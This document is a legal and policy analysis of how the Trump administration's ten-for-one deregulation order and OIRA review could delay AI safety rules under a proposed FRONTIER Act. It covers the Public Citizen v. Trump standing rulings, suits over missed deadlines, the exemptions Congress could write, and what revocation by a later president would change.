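The administration has gone from leaving AI companies alone to asking for their cooperation. Its November chip rule imposes binding AI requirements, but they are aimed at foreign access to American computing power. A reviewer in December 2026 could reasonably treat AI safety as a presidential concern, but would find no instruction to regulate American developers. Treating it as a presidential concern would have been harder a year earlier. If Trump signed the FRONTIER Act, the lack of instruction would matter less, because a reviewer would find it difficult to say that rules required by a law he had signed conflicted with his priorities.

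### Which gate could stop a rule that has its offsets?

A fully offset rule is most likely to be stopped at OIRA review. A statutory requirement overrides the Agenda controls, and Executive Order 14219 only requires officials to consider its factors. A rule based on an older statute could fail sooner if the attorney general rejected Commerce's reading of the law. But every significant AI rule must pass OIRA review, including those Congress requires, and OIRA can object to a rule's substance as well as its cost.

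The White House would be more likely to block or weaken the rule indirectly than to refuse it openly. Clark describes letters returning a draft as typically a last resort, and OIRA usually makes them public. Perhaps more often, OIRA would keep asking questions until the deadline had passed, or Commerce would weaken the rule to get it cleared. Commerce could also withdraw the draft, and OIRA's website would show the withdrawal but not who had wanted it.

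Congress might have trouble finding out which official was holding up an AI safety rule, even with the closer oversight that WilmerHale expects. Members can ask OIRA for a meeting about a rule under review, but M-25-24 tells agencies not to share drafts, or communications about their contents, with anyone outside the executive branch during the review, and it specifically names Congress. A committee could see on OIRA's public list that the rule had been waiting for 200 days and still not know who was responsible.

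## Can courts, Congress or a later president remove the constraint?

A statute outranks an executive order, so Congress could exempt AI safety rules from Executive Order 14192 with one sentence. A later president could revoke the whole order in a day. Courts are less likely to remove the constraint, because every challenge to the 2017 version failed before a judge considered whether it was lawful.

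### What gives the order its force

Agency heads follow the order mainly because they work for the President, and it gives him no new powers. Section 8, in the Federal Register text, preserves the authority that statutes give agencies and requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law". If Congress told the Commerce Department to license verifiers, the order could not excuse the department. The order has most force where Congress has let an agency decide whether to regulate, because the agency then breaks no law by choosing not to.

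Repeals must also survive in court, so Clark told agencies that the need for offsets should not be any part of their reason for a repeal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions, and they judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this test to the repeal of a car safety rule and said that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. Patent law does not include the cost of AI verifiers among the factors Commerce should consider. If Commerce wrote that it was repealing a patent regulation to make room for an AI rule, it would probably lose a court challenge.

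Clark's instruction keeps that reason out of the official explanation, but officials may still have it in mind. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. Judges rarely question whether an agency's stated reason is its real one. A repeal that is justified on other grounds should therefore survive even if Commerce also needed the credit, but a repeal without such grounds is at risk.

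### The lawsuits over the 2017 order

The advocacy group Public Citizen sued on 8 February 2017, nine days after Trump signed the two-for-one order. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the Communications Workers of America, a union, joined the suit. They argued that Congress specifies in each statute what an agency must consider in making a rule, and that no statute lets an agency base its decision to issue a rule on the repeal of unrelated ones. They said the President, by adding that condition, had taken over Congress's power to legislate, failed in his duty to execute the laws faithfully and directed agencies to act unlawfully. They also challenged OMB's guidance. Fourteen states filed a brief supporting the government.

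A federal court can decide a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an actual or imminent concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling would probably remedy. In February 2018, in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the groups challenging the 2017 order had not shown standing. For some of the delayed rules, they had not identified a member who would be harmed. For others, they had not shown that the agency would have issued the rule without the order, or that the delay substantially increased anyone's risk. The groups also said the order discouraged them from asking for new rules, since each one might require repealing two old ones. Moss answered that they had not said they had abandoned, or would abandon, any particular request.

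The groups tried again with a proposed Transportation Department rule that would have required all new light vehicles to carry radios that warn one another of a likely crash. Two members of Public Citizen wanted to buy such cars, but the technology works well only if many other cars have it. At the rate the department was cutting costs, it would have needed almost seventy years to offset the rule's cost. In February 2019 Moss found it plausible that the order was delaying the rule but held that the groups had not proved it. The second *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump* opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia attributes the difficulty partly to the government's lack of a process for disclosing which rules the order had held up. Moss let the groups put written questions to the agencies.

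The answers ended the case. The Transportation Department stated under penalty of perjury that the order had not affected any decision about when or whether to finish the car rule, and the Energy Department gave the same answer about a delayed efficiency standard for commercial water heaters. The groups had no evidence to contradict these statements. They argued that the order would eventually block the car rule, but Moss considered this too speculative. He reasoned that OMB reset the Transportation Department's allowance every year, the department might save up enough credits, and the two members might buy their cars before the rule took effect.

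In December 2019, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*, a challenge to the 2017 deregulation order, almost three years after the case began. Judge Moss nonetheless thought it "certainly plausible, and perhaps likely" that the order had delayed or derailed some rules that would have helped the plaintiff groups or their members. The sworn answers in the case covered only two rules, so they are weak evidence of the order's effect across the government.

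California, Oregon and Minnesota brought a similar suit in 2019, relying partly on rules that agencies had already repealed or relaxed, including a measure of greenhouse gas emissions from highways. In *State of California v. Trump* (2020), Judge Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed that states deserve "special solicitude" when courts assess their standing. The states still lost because they had not shown that the order caused the repeals or delays. Neither set of plaintiffs appealed, according to the Sabin Center's *Can Plaintiffs Challenge President Trump’s “10-to-1” Deregulation Order* (2025), so the cases left open whether a president may impose a regulatory budget at all.

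Nobody appears to have challenged Executive Order 14192 itself. The law firm Skadden's *Trump Administration Regulatory Litigation Tracker* (2025) listed no pending challenge in mid-May 2025, and no later suit has come to light. The Sabin Center suggests that new plaintiffs might use recent Supreme Court doctrines that limit what agencies can read into statutes. The order cites the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, and a plaintiff could argue that a law about the federal budget does not let the White House add conditions to every agency's rulemaking. A court would consider that argument only if the plaintiff first established standing.

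### Would anyone harmed by a delayed AI rule do better?

Someone who simply feared an AI catastrophe would probably have a weaker case than the car buyers. Suppose a delayed rule would have cut the yearly chance of a disaster killing 10,000 Americans by 1 in 2,000. In a population of about 340 million, the delay would raise each person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 68 million. That increase would be unlikely to meet either of Moss's requirements, a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm.

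A company that wanted to become a licensed verifier would have a much better case if Commerce's licensing rule were late. If it had already hired staff and prepared an application, it would be losing business that Congress had meant to create. That financial loss would be easier to prove than a plan to buy a car in five years.

Safety researchers might claim that the delay deprived them of information. The Act would require the largest developers to publish a redacted copy of each verifier's report, and courts sometimes recognise an injury when someone is denied information that a statute makes public. The government would answer that nobody has a right to a report before the duty to produce it begins.

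States could have a stronger claim to standing than they had in 2020. The FRONTIER Act would displace their frontier safety laws, and if the federal rules were late, California could argue that it had lost the protection of its own law and received only part of the replacement. But the Supreme Court took a cautious view of state standing in *United States v. Texas* (2023), so the "special solicitude" courts have shown states on standing may now help them less.

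Any plaintiff who challenged the order itself would still have to prove that it caused the delay. Commerce recorded no savings for fiscal year 2025, which would help the plaintiff, because at that rate the department could never offset a costly rule. The government could reply that other agencies had plenty of offsets and Commerce could have asked for some. The best evidence would be a written request from Commerce for an exemption or another agency's credits, followed by a refusal. The Transportation Department never asked for a waiver for its car rule, so the plaintiffs in that case had no refusal to show the judge. The government would probably claim that such documents were privileged.

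### What a suit over a missed deadline could achieve

A plaintiff could avoid the causation problem by suing over a missed statutory deadline instead of the order. Congress had given the Energy Department two years to finish its water heater standard, and the groups said that deadline passed in April 2018. Moss wrote that any legal wrong they suffered came from the department's failure to obey the energy statute. He did not accept that the order was the obstacle, because the 2017 guidance let agencies meet statutory deadlines before finding offsets.

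The Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". If Commerce missed the 180-day deadline, a would-be verifier could ask a judge to set a new date without proving why the department was late. Commerce could still leave the offsets until after the rule, as it could under the original deadline.

A court can order an agency to act but cannot dictate what the agency does, as the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Commerce could comply with such an order by publishing weak minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A challenger would then need a second lawsuit to show that the rule was arbitrary or did not cover what the Act required. Courts also often give late agencies more time, particularly when the subject is technical.

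A suit would achieve even less for later versions of the rules. Under the U.S. House text, a judge could order an overdue yearly review of the framework requirements but probably not a stricter rule, because the Under Secretary decides whether an update is necessary. The rules on report formats and redactions are optional, so there would be no duty for a court to enforce.

### What Congress could write

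Congress can protect an AI rule from the order in several ways, some much stronger than others. The table shows the likely effect of four of them under Clark's guidance, and whether the July text of the FRONTIER Act includes each one.

| Provision | What it would change | What would remain | In the July text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm deadline | Commerce could issue the rule before finding offsets | Commerce would owe the offsets afterwards | Yes, for three rules |
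| Duty that leaves no discretion | OIRA could not call part of the rule optional | Commerce would still owe offsets | Only in part |
| Ban on considering cost | Commerce could not weaken the standard to save money | Commerce would need offsets from other programmes | No |
| Express exemption | Neither the ten repeals nor the cost limit would apply | OIRA would still review the rule | No |

#### A duty that leaves no discretion

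Congress could itself set the minimum standards that the FRONTIER Act leaves to the Under Secretary. For example, it could require two outside teams to test whether each model gives help with biological weapons. OIRA would then find it hard to treat the second team as Commerce's choice. But only Congress could change the test when it became outdated.

Congress could also impose the requirement directly on developers, so that no agency would have to issue a rule. The Act already does this for incident reports, but the duty to hire a verifier still depends on Commerce.

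A default provision could close this gap. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed its final deadline, the law would ban the remaining untreated waste from landfills. The FRONTIER Act could similarly let qualified auditors act as verifiers until Commerce had issued its licensing rule. This default would come from the statute, so it should need no offsets. Companies that disliked it would also have a reason to want the rule finished.

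#### A ban on considering cost

The Clean Air Act bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets national air quality standards. A similar ban in an AI law would prevent Commerce from choosing a weaker safety standard for lack of savings to offset the cost. Commerce would still have to find those savings, but it could do so by cutting patent and fishing regulations.

Barring Commerce from considering cost might even make the budget problem worse, because it might choose a more expensive standard and then need larger savings to offset it. A ban also fits poorly with the FRONTIER Act, which weighs a model's benefits against its risks.

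#### An express exemption

Congress could most reliably protect the rule by stating in the Act that neither Executive Order 14192 nor any similar later order applies to regulations issued under it. If the exemption did not cover later orders, a president could impose the same limits in a new one. The ten-for-one requirement applies "unless prohibited by law", so the exemption would override it under the order's own terms. OIRA could still object to the rule on other grounds unless Congress limited that review too.

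The July text contains no such sentence, although it does restrict the President elsewhere. Under section 8, any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders. The bill also requires all its regulations to follow section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. That section contains the good cause exception, so an urgent rule issued without public comment could still qualify for the national security exemption.

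### Votes, vetoes and a statutory regulatory budget

Trump could still veto a bill containing an exemption if control of Congress changes in January 2027. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. An exemption would also require Trump to sign away part of his own deregulation policy, and Republicans who support AI safety rules might not want to vote for that. The sponsors might do better to leave the exemption out and ask the White House to grant one when Trump signs the bill.

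Congress could instead add a rider to a spending bill, forbidding officials to use federal money to apply the order to AI safety rules. Such riders are common and are easier to pass as part of a large package. They usually last only as long as the funding, so Congress would have to renew the rider every year.

Without the other chamber's agreement or the President's signature, a House or Senate committee can demand Commerce's requests for exemptions and OMB's replies, and can publish what it receives. A plaintiff would need those documents to prove that the order had delayed a rule. The White House could resist by claiming executive privilege, and the resulting dispute could last longer than the delay.

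Some Republicans have instead tried to put regulatory budgets into statute. Senator Mike Lee's Article I Regulatory Budget Act would have had Congress set the limits on regulatory costs, and a 2017 House bill from Mark Meadows would have written a budget much like Trump's first one into law. Neither passed, and a new attempt would be unlikely to succeed if Democrats held a majority in either chamber.

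A statutory budget would constrain an AI rule much more than the order does, because a later president could not revoke it. It could also let AI developers sue. Moss noted that standing is relatively easy to establish for a party the agency regulates and harder for people who want it to regulate someone else. This difference hardly matters under the order, because section 8 lets nobody enforce the offsets in court. If Congress made them enforceable, a developer could ask a court to strike down a safety rule because Commerce had finished only nine of the ten required repeals. Congress could protect AI rules by exempting them in the same statute or a later one.

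### Revocation, and the repeal of the AI rule itself

President Biden revoked the two-for-one order on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, and told agencies to rescind the measures that carried it out. He didn't need approval from Congress or a public comment period. The next inauguration is on 20 January 2029. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 April 2027, its rules would be due almost sixteen months before that inauguration.

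Revocation would help most if Commerce had already issued the rules under the deadline exemption and still had to repeal other regulations to offset them, because that requirement would end with the order. If Commerce had never written the rules, revocation would help less, since the department would still have to draft them and take comments, and any regulations it had repealed in the meantime would stay repealed.

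Revoking the order would not settle the matter for long either. When the regulatory budget returned in 2025, agencies could count savings from repealing rules they had issued during the gap. Two of the largest repeals of 2025 undid Biden-era rules on company ownership reports and nursing home staffing levels. An AI safety rule issued without offsets in 2029 could likewise be repealed for savings in 2033.

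Congress could speed up such a repeal. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can use a fast-track vote to overturn rules that agencies finished in the last months of the previous Congress. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a later law allows it. The agency would generally get credit for a rule overturned this way, but it gets none if a court strikes down a rule it issued after noon on 20 January 2025. An agency that expected to lose a lawsuit over its AI rule would therefore have a reason to repeal the rule before the judgment.

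Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could not lawfully repeal the three required rules without replacing them, but it could still weaken them. If Commerce cut the example rule's running cost from $50 million to $20 million a year from 2030, it could claim savings of about $286 million in present value and count the change as one of its ten deregulatory actions. Opponents could challenge that decision directly. They would be in a better position than the plaintiffs in the 2017 case because Commerce would have to publish the change and its reasons, so they would not have to prove that the order had caused it.
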